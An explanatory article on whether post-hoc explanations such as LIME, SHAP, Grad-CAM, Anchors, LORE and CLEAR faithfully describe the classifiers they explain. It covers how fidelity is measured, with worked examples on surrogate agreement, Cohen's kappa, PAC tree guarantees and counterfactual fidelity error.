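# Do explanations of a classifier match what it does? Fidelity of post-hoc explanations and its measurement

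## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label photographs "wolf" or "husky", or brain scans "stroke" or "no stroke". It calculates a score for each class, usually a probability, and outputs the class with the highest score. Most classifiers for images and text are now neural networks, which calculate these scores using a great many parameters adjusted during training. Nobody can tell why a network made a decision just by looking at its parameters.

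Post-hoc explanation methods are separate procedures, applied after training, that explain why a classifier gave a certain output. A small decision tree does not need such a method, because a person can follow its branches to the answer. A neural network's explanation is produced separately from the network, so it can misdescribe the network. An explanation is faithful if it describes the classifier's input-output behaviour correctly. Fidelity is a measured degree of faithfulness, and a fidelity figure always depends on the measure and the set of inputs used.

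Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, describe a classifier and its explainer as two functions. The classifier *f* takes an input *x* and returns a class *f(x)*. The explainer *e* takes the same *x* and returns an explanation *e(x)*, such as "contains a zebra" for a landscape photograph that *f* has labelled "savannah". This set-up does not require *e* to depend on *f*, so *e* could return "contains a zebra" for every picture.

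### Four forms of explanation

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, fitted to imitate the classifier. A global surrogate imitates it over all inputs, and a local one only near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local method. LIME makes altered copies of an input by removing random words from a text or hiding random patches of an image. It records the classifier's score for each copy and fits a weighted sum to those scores, with the copies closest to the original counting most. Its output is a short list of words or patches, each with a weight for or against the class.

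An attribution map gives an importance value to each part of an input. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) gives each feature a value for a single prediction, and the values add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed baseline. For images, the map is usually a heat map laid over the picture. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016, *Grad-CAM*) uses the gradients of a chosen class's score at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarse heat map of the regions that raise that score. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes its "relevance" back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share (see the survey by Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*).

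A rule states a condition under which the classifier predicts a certain class. Anchors explains a single prediction with a rule made of feature ranges or words, and most inputs that satisfy the rule get the same class as the original input. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that the classifier assigns to a different class, ideally the closest such version. For a refused loan application, it might be the same application with a higher income, which would have been approved.

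These forms overlap. LIME fits a surrogate model, but the weights it outputs form an attribution map. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues acknowledge that both LIME and SHAP would fit more than one category in their classification.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier of wolves and huskies by training it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight decisions were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. Ten students said they trusted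 the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations of the same ten decisions, three students trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Two heat maps for the husky misclassified as a wolf could look very different. One highlights the snow around the dog, which looks like a malfunction. The other highlights the muzzle and ears, where a person would look. The first map is faithful because the snow changed the classifier's score. The second is unfaithful, even though it looks right.

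The example helps distinguish faithfulness from three properties that people often confuse with it. One is the classifier's accuracy, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly. Faithfulness is about how well the explanation matches the classifier, so an inaccurate classifier can have a faithful explanation. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a classifier works the way one would expect. Ribeiro and colleagues also examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages that the researchers collected separately on the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. An explanation based on theological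 vocabulary would have seemed consistent with the 94% accuracy, but it would have misdescribed the classifier.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. The snow map is not very plausible until one knows how the training photographs were chosen. Recent experiments suggest that plausibility and fidelity change independently in practice. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training schemes that constrain a classifier's explanations as well as its answers. Under these schemes, plausibility rose more reliably than fidelity, and more plausible explanations did not mean that the classifier relied less on shortcuts such as the snow.

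Localisation measures the overlap between a heat map and a region that an expert has marked. If a classifier relies on the snow around a dog and the expert outlines the dog, a map of the dog scores close to perfect and a map of the snow close to zero, even though the map of the snow is the faithful one. A localisation test therefore measures faithfulness only if the classifier uses the marked object, which is the point in doubt. Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation and faithfulness separately when they evaluated Grad-CAM. In their localisation test, two older methods, CAM and c-MWP, had error rates of 57.2% and 70.9%. But when they compared the maps with how far the classifier's score moved as they masked patches of the image, c-MWP did slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.220 against 0.208 for CAM. The difference is small and the two tests used different photographs, so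 the results show only that a method's rank in one test need not carry over to the other.

### From rule extraction to faithfulness

Researchers in this field used the term "fidelity" well before heat maps. In the late 1980s Stephen Gallant devised a routine for extracting logical rules from a simple neural network, and Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, treats it as the origin of a line of research. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported the accuracy and fidelity of trees produced by TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree to imitate it. They defined accuracy as the percentage of test examples that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree and the network agree. On heart-disease records the tree had an accuracy of 81.8% and a fidelity of 94.1%. On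 a set of DNA sequences the tree's accuracy was 87.6% and its fidelity was 85.7%, so it matched the correct labels slightly more often than it matched the network.

A 1995 survey by Robert Andrews and colleagues made fidelity one of four criteria for judging rules extracted from neural networks, along with accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou objected that rules cannot always have both fidelity and accuracy. When the network gets an example wrong, rules that copy the mistake gain fidelity but lose accuracy, and rules that correct it do the reverse. Zhou argued that the choice between the two should depend on the purpose of the rules. Someone who wants a readable and accurate classifier can ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network, which is the aim of post-hoc explanation, should ignore accuracy, and should even be unhappy with rules that do better than the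 network, since such rules cannot show how it works.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation can hardly be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model, so they asked only for *local* fidelity, meaning agreement with the classifier in the neighbourhood of one input. Local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature that decides one case may hardly matter in most others.

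By then many methods produced pictures or text that people could judge by eye, and fidelity was more likely to be confused with persuasiveness than with accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) listed fidelity and "persuasibility" as separate properties. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, a distinction they credited to earlier writers. They complained that most researchers did not say which of the two they were testing, and warned that confusing them was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program reached it.

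Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not ask people to rate explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. Nor should the test use human-made reference answers, since an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well. Better performance by users does not show that explanations are faithful either. As an example, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although all the highlights were random. People can still take part in some tests. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe tests in which a person sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's decision. The prediction is checked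 against the model's output, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always disagree on some input, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. It is more useful to assess, with a fidelity measure, how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

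### Behaviour or mechanism

Jacovi and Goldberg described a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's "reasoning process". This could mean that the explanation must match the model's outputs, or that it must match how the model computes them. For example, two programs might decide whether a whole number is divisible by three, one by carrying out the division and the other by adding up the digits and checking the sum. "It answers yes for 3, 6, 9 and so on" is true of both programs, but "it adds up the digits" is true of only one, and no list of inputs and outputs could show which.

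An explanation can be faithful in a behavioural sense, if it gets the relation between inputs and outputs right, or in a mechanistic sense, if it correctly describes the computation inside the classifier. Researchers often switch between the two. Dasgupta and colleagues open by asking that explanations reflect a classifier's "inner workings", but then measure only predictions, for instance whether all the pictures with the explanation "contains a zebra" receive the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out the assumption that would justify this switch, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They did not claim that it holds, and the divisibility programs are a counterexample. Agreement between outputs can therefore support a behavioural claim directly, but it supports a mechanistic claim only when combined with further evidence or assumptions.

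The mechanistic reading is still current, especially in work on language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness by the model's underlying reasoning process, and adds that researchers cannot observe that process directly and have to use proxies. Fidelity measures belong to the behavioural reading, which some recent papers also support. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) singles out statements that a single query to the model can prove or refute. A counterfactual is one such statement, because running the classifier on the changed input shows whether the class changes. The paper acknowledges that such easily checked statements may tell a user less than a richer explanation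 would.

Faithfulness is harder to define for a heat map, because a heat map does not come with a definite statement. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the problem to what an explanation is taken to mean. If an explanation highlights part of the input, one person may take this to mean that the score depends on that part, and another that the part is enough to keep the score high. Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" whenever a picture contains snow or pine trees, and a photograph has both. The snow is enough for "wolf", yet removing it does not change the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI,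 requires a map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. This standard is sensible, but it does not settle whether the snow in the photograph counts as a substantial influence.

### Who depends on it

A clinician may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In their survey, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe how researchers applied explanation methods to systems that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that the systems relied on the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A method that highlighted the lungs regardless of what the systems used would have hidden this problem. Even a faithful explanation, however, does not necessarily show everywhere the disease is present. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that a classifier for Alzheimer's disease may need only a few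 brain regions to perform at its best, and the regions it ignores may also be diseased.

Developers can use an explanation to decide how to repair a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. If the maps had wrongly highlighted white coats, the researchers would have looked for the fault in the wrong place. That the repair worked is some evidence that the maps were faithful, although balancing the pictures might have helped whatever the maps showed.

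An auditor has to consider that whoever explains a classifier's decision may prefer a harmless answer. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and if a scoring system made the decision, the official interpretation of the rules limits those reasons to factors "actually scored". Shanklin and colleagues note that Congress wanted the notices partly to discourage discrimination, reasoning that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. With an unfaithful explanation, a lender could print "short credit history" on a notice when a protected characteristic had driven the score. The notice would look normal, so the auditor would have to examine the classifier to discover the real reason.

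## How is the match between a substitute model and the classifier measured?

### Agreement over all inputs

The simplest measure of a global surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the classifier. Craven and Shavlik used this measure for their TREPAN trees. Besides the heart-disease and DNA results mentioned earlier, they reported a fidelity of 95.9% on congressional voting records, with trees of at most 15 branching points. They calculated these figures on test examples not used to grow the trees, which matters because a tree with enough branches could memorise the network's answers on the examples it was grown from.

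Yang and colleagues found that work on surrogates mainly compared how well the surrogate and the original model performed on the task. This is a looser test, because two models can have similar accuracy but make their mistakes on different examples. In Craven and Shavlik's DNA results, the network classified 90.6% of the sequences correctly and the tree 87.6%, but the two disagreed on 14.3% of the sequences.

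Case-by-case agreement has a trap of its own when one class is much more common than the other. Suppose a classifier calls 95 of 100 scans healthy and the other five strokes. A surrogate that always outputs "healthy" has a fidelity of 95%, although it tells us nothing about what makes the classifier output "stroke". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

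Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the two models assigned labels independently, each at its usual rate. Here it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. A second surrogate finds four of the five strokes and also outputs "stroke" for three scans that the classifier calls healthy. Its fidelity is 96%, only one point higher, but its kappa is about 0.65. It also helps to report agreement separately for each class. For strokes, the constant surrogate agrees with the classifier on none of the five scans, and the second surrogate agrees on four.

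### A guarantee for extracted trees

Fidelity measured on a test set is an estimate, and would differ somewhat on another test set. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee instead in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework from machine learning theory. The paper defines probabilistic fidelity as the probability that the tree and the classifier agree on an input drawn from a given distribution.

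The user chooses a tolerated disagreement ε and a tolerated risk of failure δ. An algorithm draws *m* inputs, asks the classifier to label them and grows a tree that gets at most *k* of those labels wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tree's probabilistic fidelity is at least 1 − ε, provided that *m* is at least *k*/ε and

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

|H| is the number of different trees that the algorithm could have returned. The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that a bad one fits the sample by luck, so a larger |H| calls for more inputs.

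Ozaki and colleagues tried this on four language models from the BERT family, which fill in a missing word. Each model had to begin a sentence with "he" or "she", given a period of birth, a place and an occupation. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and no mistakes allowed, the formula required 124 sentences for a tree with three branching points and 321 for one with 18. Only the trees with 18 branching points reproduced every training label for all four models, so their fidelity is guaranteed to be at least 80%, with 90% confidence. But the template allowed only 360 different sentences, so the researchers could have queried all of them and calculated the fidelity exactly. The method is more useful when the inputs can't all be listed.

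The guarantee requires inputs drawn independently from the distribution it covers, so a tree fitted to one hospital's scans has no guarantee for another's. It also requires a classifier with two classes and a finite set of candidate trees. Ozaki and colleagues also assume "realizability", meaning that one of the candidate trees matches the classifier exactly, which is unlikely when the tree is small and the classifier is a large neural network. Even with ε = 0.05, the surrogate that calls every scan healthy would satisfy the guarantee, because healthy scans are so common.

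### Fitting a weighted sum near one input

An overall fidelity score can also hide large differences between regions of the input space. TREPAN uses these differences to decide where to grow its tree. For each unfinished branch, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach the branch by the rate at which the tree and the classifier disagree on them, then expands the branch with the highest product. But someone who wants a single decision explained needs the substitute to match the classifier well near that input.

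LIME's measure of the mismatch near an input, in the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, is

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over altered copies of the input *x*. For each copy *z*, *z′* is a list of ones and zeros showing which words or image patches are still present. *f(z)* is the classifier's score for the copy, and *g(z′)* is the surrogate's prediction of that score. Squaring the difference makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The weight π_x(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is a width that someone has to choose. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02. LIME looks for the weighted sum *g* that has the smallest loss while using no more than a set number of words or patches.

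The result therefore depends on the neighbourhood as well as the classifier. For example, if the score depends on a single feature, *f(x) = x²*, and the explanation is at *x* = 1, the best line in a very small neighbourhood is 2*x* − 1, the tangent at that point. At *x* = 1.1 the line gives 1.2 and the true score is 1.21, an error of 0.01. At *x* = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4, an error of 1. If every value between 0 and 2 counts equally, the best line becomes 2*x* − 2/3. If the copies all lie between 0 and 1, as they might when a perturbation can only reduce a feature, the slope falls from 2 to 1, and the feature seems half as important.

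Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make assumptions of this kind. They want studies to report these assumptions along with the explanations.

Analysts often summarise the fit with a weighted R². This is one minus the ratio of the weighted sum of the surrogate's squared errors to the weighted sum of the squared deviations of the classifier's scores from their average. For the line 2*x* − 2/3 on the interval from 0 to 2, R² is 0.94, which most people would call a good fit. But at *x* = 1, the input being explained, the line gives 1.33 and the true score is 1. If the classifier changed its decision at a score of 1.2, the surrogate would put this input in the wrong class. R² is still high because it averages this error with all the others, and an error of a third is small relative to scores that range from 0 to 4.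 Conversely, where the score is nearly flat, a surrogate can be right to three decimal places and still have an R² close to zero. The designers of CLEAR, a later method built around counterfactuals, criticised LIME for not measuring errors in individual predictions.

The measured match also depends on which copies are used for the test. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, as far as they know, LIME implementations do not hold back any altered copies for validation. The surrogate can then overfit, matching the few copies used to fit it but missing others from the same neighbourhood. Li (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proves a bound on how much worse explanations can be on unseen data than on the data used to fit them. A simpler precaution is to generate new copies and calculate the loss on those.

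Sometimes no choice of neighbourhood will help. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding patches cannot reveal this, because the colour is everywhere. They also note that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

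### Contributions that add up to the score

SHAP also produces a weighted sum, but one that has to be exact at the input being explained. Lundberg and Lee call this condition local accuracy:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the baseline, the score when every feature is missing, and each other term is one feature's contribution. LIME's weighting can break this condition, as the line 2*x* − 2/3 did at *x* = 1. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's satisfies the condition if the altered copies are given a different set of weights. These weights are infinite for the untouched input and for the input with every feature removed, so the sum must be exact for both.

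The substitute model can still be wrong whenever only some of the features are present. The classifier from earlier outputs "wolf" for any picture with snow *or* pine trees. Suppose its score is 1 for such pictures and 0 for all others, and a photograph contains both. SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages the change in score that each one brings. Whichever feature comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets 0.5, and together they make 1, as local accuracy requires.

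A second classifier gives a score of 1 only when the photograph contains both snow *and* pine trees. The feature added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 1, so each again contributes 0.5 when averaged over both orders. If we remove the snow, the weighted sum is 0.5 for both classifiers, but the "or" classifier's score stays at 1 and the "and" classifier's falls to 0. The two classifiers therefore have the same explanation, and local accuracy holds for both, even though they respond differently to this perturbation.

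A similar result holds for gradients, which describe how steeply the score changes at one input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if all one knows about a classifier is that its score is some polynomial, the score and gradient at one input do not restrict the labels of any finite set of other inputs, because some polynomial fits any choice of labels. The gradient becomes informative if there is a known limit on how steep the function can be and how fast its slope can change. For example, the slope of *x²* changes by 2 for every unit of *x*, which is why its tangent at *x* = 1, the line 2*x* − 1, is wrong by the square of the distance from 1. Such a limit is usually unknown for a neural network, so one has to test the explanation on nearby inputs.

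### Rules that state where they apply

A weighted sum comes with no indication of how far from the original input it holds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, show a film review in which LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, because the phrase is "not bad". A reader who applied this to "not good" would be misled. Their alternative is a rule such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the classifier predicts positive", with two figures to describe it:

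precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that rule A holds for z)

coverage(A) = P(rule A holds for z)

The input *z* is a random draw from a perturbation distribution. For text, the method replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds conditions, sampling until there is high confidence that the precision is above a threshold, which was 95% in the experiments. It keeps the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass.

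Neither precision nor coverage means much without the other. A rule that lists every feature of the input has perfect precision but covers almost nothing. For one person whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, close to the decision threshold, the anchor had to include nine of the record's twelve features. The empty rule "any scan" explains nothing, but for a healthy scan among the 100 described earlier, it has 95% precision and covers everything.

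The researchers tested anchors on records about income, reoffending and loans, with three types of classifier for each. They took anchors from one set of records and applied them to another. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, and coverage between 1.1% and 28.6%. Two of the nine precision averages were slightly below the 95% threshold, which applied to the sampled perturbations and not to these new records. When a simulated user applied LIME's weighted sums to every new record, however distant, precision was only 65.7% to 81.0%. Another simulated user applied them only above a predicted probability that the researchers tuned to match the anchors' precision. LIME then had higher coverage in five of the nine cases, and anchors in four. A real user could not do this tuning, because it required the classifier's predictions on the test set.

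The same trade-off appeared in a study where 26 students predicted what a classifier would do and could answer "I don't know". On the income data, after seeing one LIME explanation, they made a prediction for 89.2% of the records and were right 68.3% of the time. After seeing one anchor, they made a prediction for only 43.1% of the records, but all of these predictions were right.

*Anchors* takes its perturbations from a fixed distribution, whereas LORE, introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), searches for useful ones. It repeatedly mixes and mutates copies of the input, keeping those that stay close to it, until it has about 1,000 neighbours, half with the same class as the input and half with the other class. It then fits a decision tree to the neighbours. The branch that the input follows gives a rule, and branches that end in the other class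 give counterfactual rules, which describe what would have to change for the input to get that class.

The paper reports how well the tree matches the classifier on several different sets of inputs, averaged over three datasets and three types of classifier:

| Where the tree and the classifier are compared | Result |
|---|---|
| All the neighbours used to fit the tree | 0.993 |
| Neighbours covered by the rule | 0.959 |
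| Neighbours covered by the counterfactual rules | 0.756 |
| The input being explained | 0.962 |
| A counterfactual built from the tree | 0.588 |

The top three rows are F1 scores. For a given class, F1 combines the share of the tree's predictions of that class that the classifier also makes and the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that the tree reproduces. The other two rows are plain rates of agreement. LORE's fidelity could be reported as 99%, the tree's fit to its own training data, or as 59%, the figure for the inputs that matter to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

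The paper also compares LORE with a single global tree. On German credit records, LORE's fidelity was 0.988 and the global tree's was 0.571. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the paper scored each tree on the inputs used to fit it, which were generated neighbours for LORE and real records for the global tree. On the real records, LORE agreed with the classifiers 92.5% of the time and the global tree 88.0%. The global tree's 0.571 and 88.0% are the F1 and the plain agreement for the same predictions on the same records. They probably differ because the classifiers put most applicants in one class, as in the example with the scans.

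### Consistency and sufficiency

The measures so far need a surrogate that makes predictions or a rule with a stated class. Dasgupta and colleagues wanted measures that would also work for an explainer whose inner workings are unknown. Their "consistency" is the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same class. Their "sufficiency" is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies has the same class, even if the explainer gave that input a different explanation. Suppose the explainer gives the explanation "contains a zebra" for one savannah picture and "contains a baobab tree" for another that also contains a zebra. The second picture counts towards the sufficiency of "contains a zebra" but not its consistency.

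For Anchors, sufficiency at one input is the same as precision. Dasgupta and colleagues measure sufficiency by comparing the classes of different, unaltered inputs. Researchers who test heat maps use the word for a different test, in which they keep only the highlighted parts of a single input and check whether the score stays high.

High consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that prints "muzzle" whenever the classifier outputs "wolf" and "tail" whenever it outputs "husky" is perfectly consistent even if the classifier uses only snow, because the words work as a code for the class. Measuring sufficiency would reveal the problem, since huskies have muzzles too. SHAP is also perfectly consistent, because local accuracy requires the contributions and the baseline to add up to the classifier's score. Two inputs with the same contributions and baseline must therefore have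 the same score. This doesn't show whether the contributions would predict the effect of removing a feature.

To estimate either measure, one takes a sample of *n* inputs and calculates

estimate = (1/n) · Σ (N_same − 1) / (N_all − 1)

For each input in the sample, N_all is the number of other sampled inputs that have the same explanation, or to which the explanation applies, and N_same is how many of those also have the same class. If ten pictures have the explanation "contains a zebra" and the classifier labels nine of them savannah, each of the nine contributes N_same/N_all = 8/9 and the tenth contributes 0, so the average over the ten is 0.8. An input whose explanation matches no other input in the sample also contributes 0.

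This last convention can make the estimate far too low. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most 4/*n* plus a term for explanations that are rare in the sample, so the number of inputs needed grows with the number of different explanations. In one experiment, they used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves as both the classifier and the explainer, so the true value was 1. The estimate needed 4,300 records to reach 0.9. An explainer that highlighted every word of a film review also had a true value of 1, but its estimate was 0 because no two reviews were the same. They also prove that when all explanations are distinct, no estimator can distinguish a perfect explainer from one whose consistency and sufficiency are only 0.5.

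SHAP has this problem because its contributions are decimal numbers that almost never repeat. On census records used to predict income, its estimated consistency was 0.02, even though the true value is 1. Grouping similar explanations helps, but how much depends on the method. One form of rounding raised the estimate to 0.95, while grouping by the rank order of the contributions raised it only to 0.15.

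Which explainer scores best can also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues randomly split the census records into two groups, putting about three quarters of the lower earners in the first and about three quarters of the higher earners in the second. Of the four explainers they compared, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group, at 0.934, and SHAP had the highest in the second, at 0.885. The researchers advise against using an explainer in practice before checking it on the population concerned.

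### Eight methods as local approximation

Methods other than LIME also depend on a neighbourhood. Han and colleagues showed that eight well-known methods are all forms of what they call local function approximation. Each method finds the weighted sum *g* that minimises the average loss over random perturbations of the input. The methods differ in the perturbations they use and in whether *g* has to match the classifier's score or its gradient.

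| Method | Perturbation | What *g* has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Remove random sets of features, with small removals counting most | Score |
| Kernel SHAP | Remove random sets of features, with Lundberg and Lee's weights | Score |
| Occlusion | Remove one feature at a time | Score |
| C-LIME | Add random noise | Score |
| SmoothGrad | Add random noise | Gradient |
| Vanilla gradients | Add vanishingly small noise | Gradient |
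| Integrated gradients | Scale the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient × input | Scale the whole input by a factor just below 1 | Gradient |

Grad-CAM and several other methods do not fit this scheme, so their heat maps need a different kind of test.

For *f(x) = x²* at *x* = 1, the vanilla gradient is 2, while integrated gradients and occlusion, with 0 as the replacement value, both give 1. Both answers are valid, but for different questions. If *x* rises to 1.1, the true score is 1.21; using 2 predicts 1.2, while using 1 predicts 1.1. If *x* drops to 0, using 1 correctly predicts a score of 0, while using 2 predicts −1.

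Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case loss that any function of the allowed simple form can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst loss is at least *d*. If the classifier is itself a weighted sum, *d* is zero and the theorem is trivial. For a neural network, *d* will usually be large. Han and colleagues prove the theorem by building a neighbourhood around one input that the explanation gets badly wrong. That input may be far from the original or quite unrealistic, so the theorem does not show that explanations fail on inputs anyone cares about.

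Since no method is best everywhere, Han and colleagues propose that a method should at least recover the classifier when it is already simple enough to serve as its own explanation. They tested this with a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad recovered the model's weights. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input instead gave each weight multiplied by the feature's value. That product reasonably measures how much a feature contributed, but anyone who reads it as a weight will misjudge the effect of a small change in the feature. The researchers therefore recommend methods that add noise for continuous data, and methods that remove features when those features are either present or absent.

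They then trained a neural network on the same data and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. To compare the methods, they perturbed the features each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction changed. A smaller change counted as better. When they set the features to zero, the five methods that had failed to recover the weights did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best. The network and the explanations were the same in both tests, so different methods looked more faithful only because the perturbation was different.

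## Can an explanation predict what would change the classifier's decision?

A rejected loan applicant will want to know what would have changed the decision. LORE's designers ran the classifier on counterfactuals built from their decision trees, and it agreed with the tree on 59% of them. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, made this check part of the explanation. Their method, CLEAR, estimates how much each feature would have to change to alter the classifier's decision, compares the estimate with the change the classifier actually requires, and reports the error to the user.

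### Why a counterfactual needs an equation

White and d'Avila Garcez start from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, in which explaining an event means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Answering them requires a generalisation that relates changes in the causes to changes in the effect. For a classifier, the causes are the input features, the effect is the score, and a regression equation can serve as the generalisation.

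A counterfactual alone is not enough to predict what else would change a classifier's decision. Suppose a bank's classifier turns down Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and would have accepted him at $35,000. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, point out that the classifier might have ignored his salary until it reached exactly $35,000, or might have accepted him at $34,000 if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is true in both cases, so Mr Jones cannot tell from it which one applies.

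LIME provides an equation, but it doesn't calculate where the decision would change or show the user how closely the equation matches the classifier's scores. White and d'Avila Garcez wrote in 2019 that an interpretable explanation with poor fidelity "is not an explanation, it is just misinformation".

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed counterfactual methods and concluded that they lack a basis in causal theory and deliver spurious correlations. This is a serious objection if Mr Jones wants advice, because he might have to change jobs to earn more, and the bank might then mark him down for having a new employer. But a counterfactual can be bad advice and still describe the classifier correctly, since a researcher can change the salary in the input and leave everything else the same.

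### How CLEAR works

CLEAR explains a single prediction in five steps:

1. For each feature, it starts at the input and moves that feature in regular steps, keeping the others fixed, until the classifier's decision changes. This gives the actual flipping change.
2. It generates 50,000 artificial inputs, runs the classifier on them and keeps about 200 that lie near the original. It balances these between the classes, so that they cover the space from the input to just beyond the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another.
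3. It fits a regression to the 200 inputs and forces the curve through the original input, so that the equation gives the right score there. The equation can include squares and products of features.
4. For each feature, it solves the equation to find the value at which the decision should change. This gives the estimated flipping change.
5. It compares the two:

fidelity error = | estimated change − actual change |

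If the errors are too large, the user can allow more terms in the equation and try again.

White and d'Avila Garcez describe a neural network that gave one patient in a set of diabetes records a 0.72 probability of having diabetes. The feature values are standardised, so they can be negative.

| Feature | Patient's value | Flip according to the regression | Flip according to the classifier | Fidelity error |
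|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.24 | −0.72 | −1.08 | 0.37 |
| Body mass index | 0.65 | −0.73 | −0.89 | 0.17 |
| Age | 0.36 | −0.74 | −0.92 | 0.18 |

(The errors for glucose and body mass index differ by 0.01 from what the table's other columns give, presumably because of rounding.)

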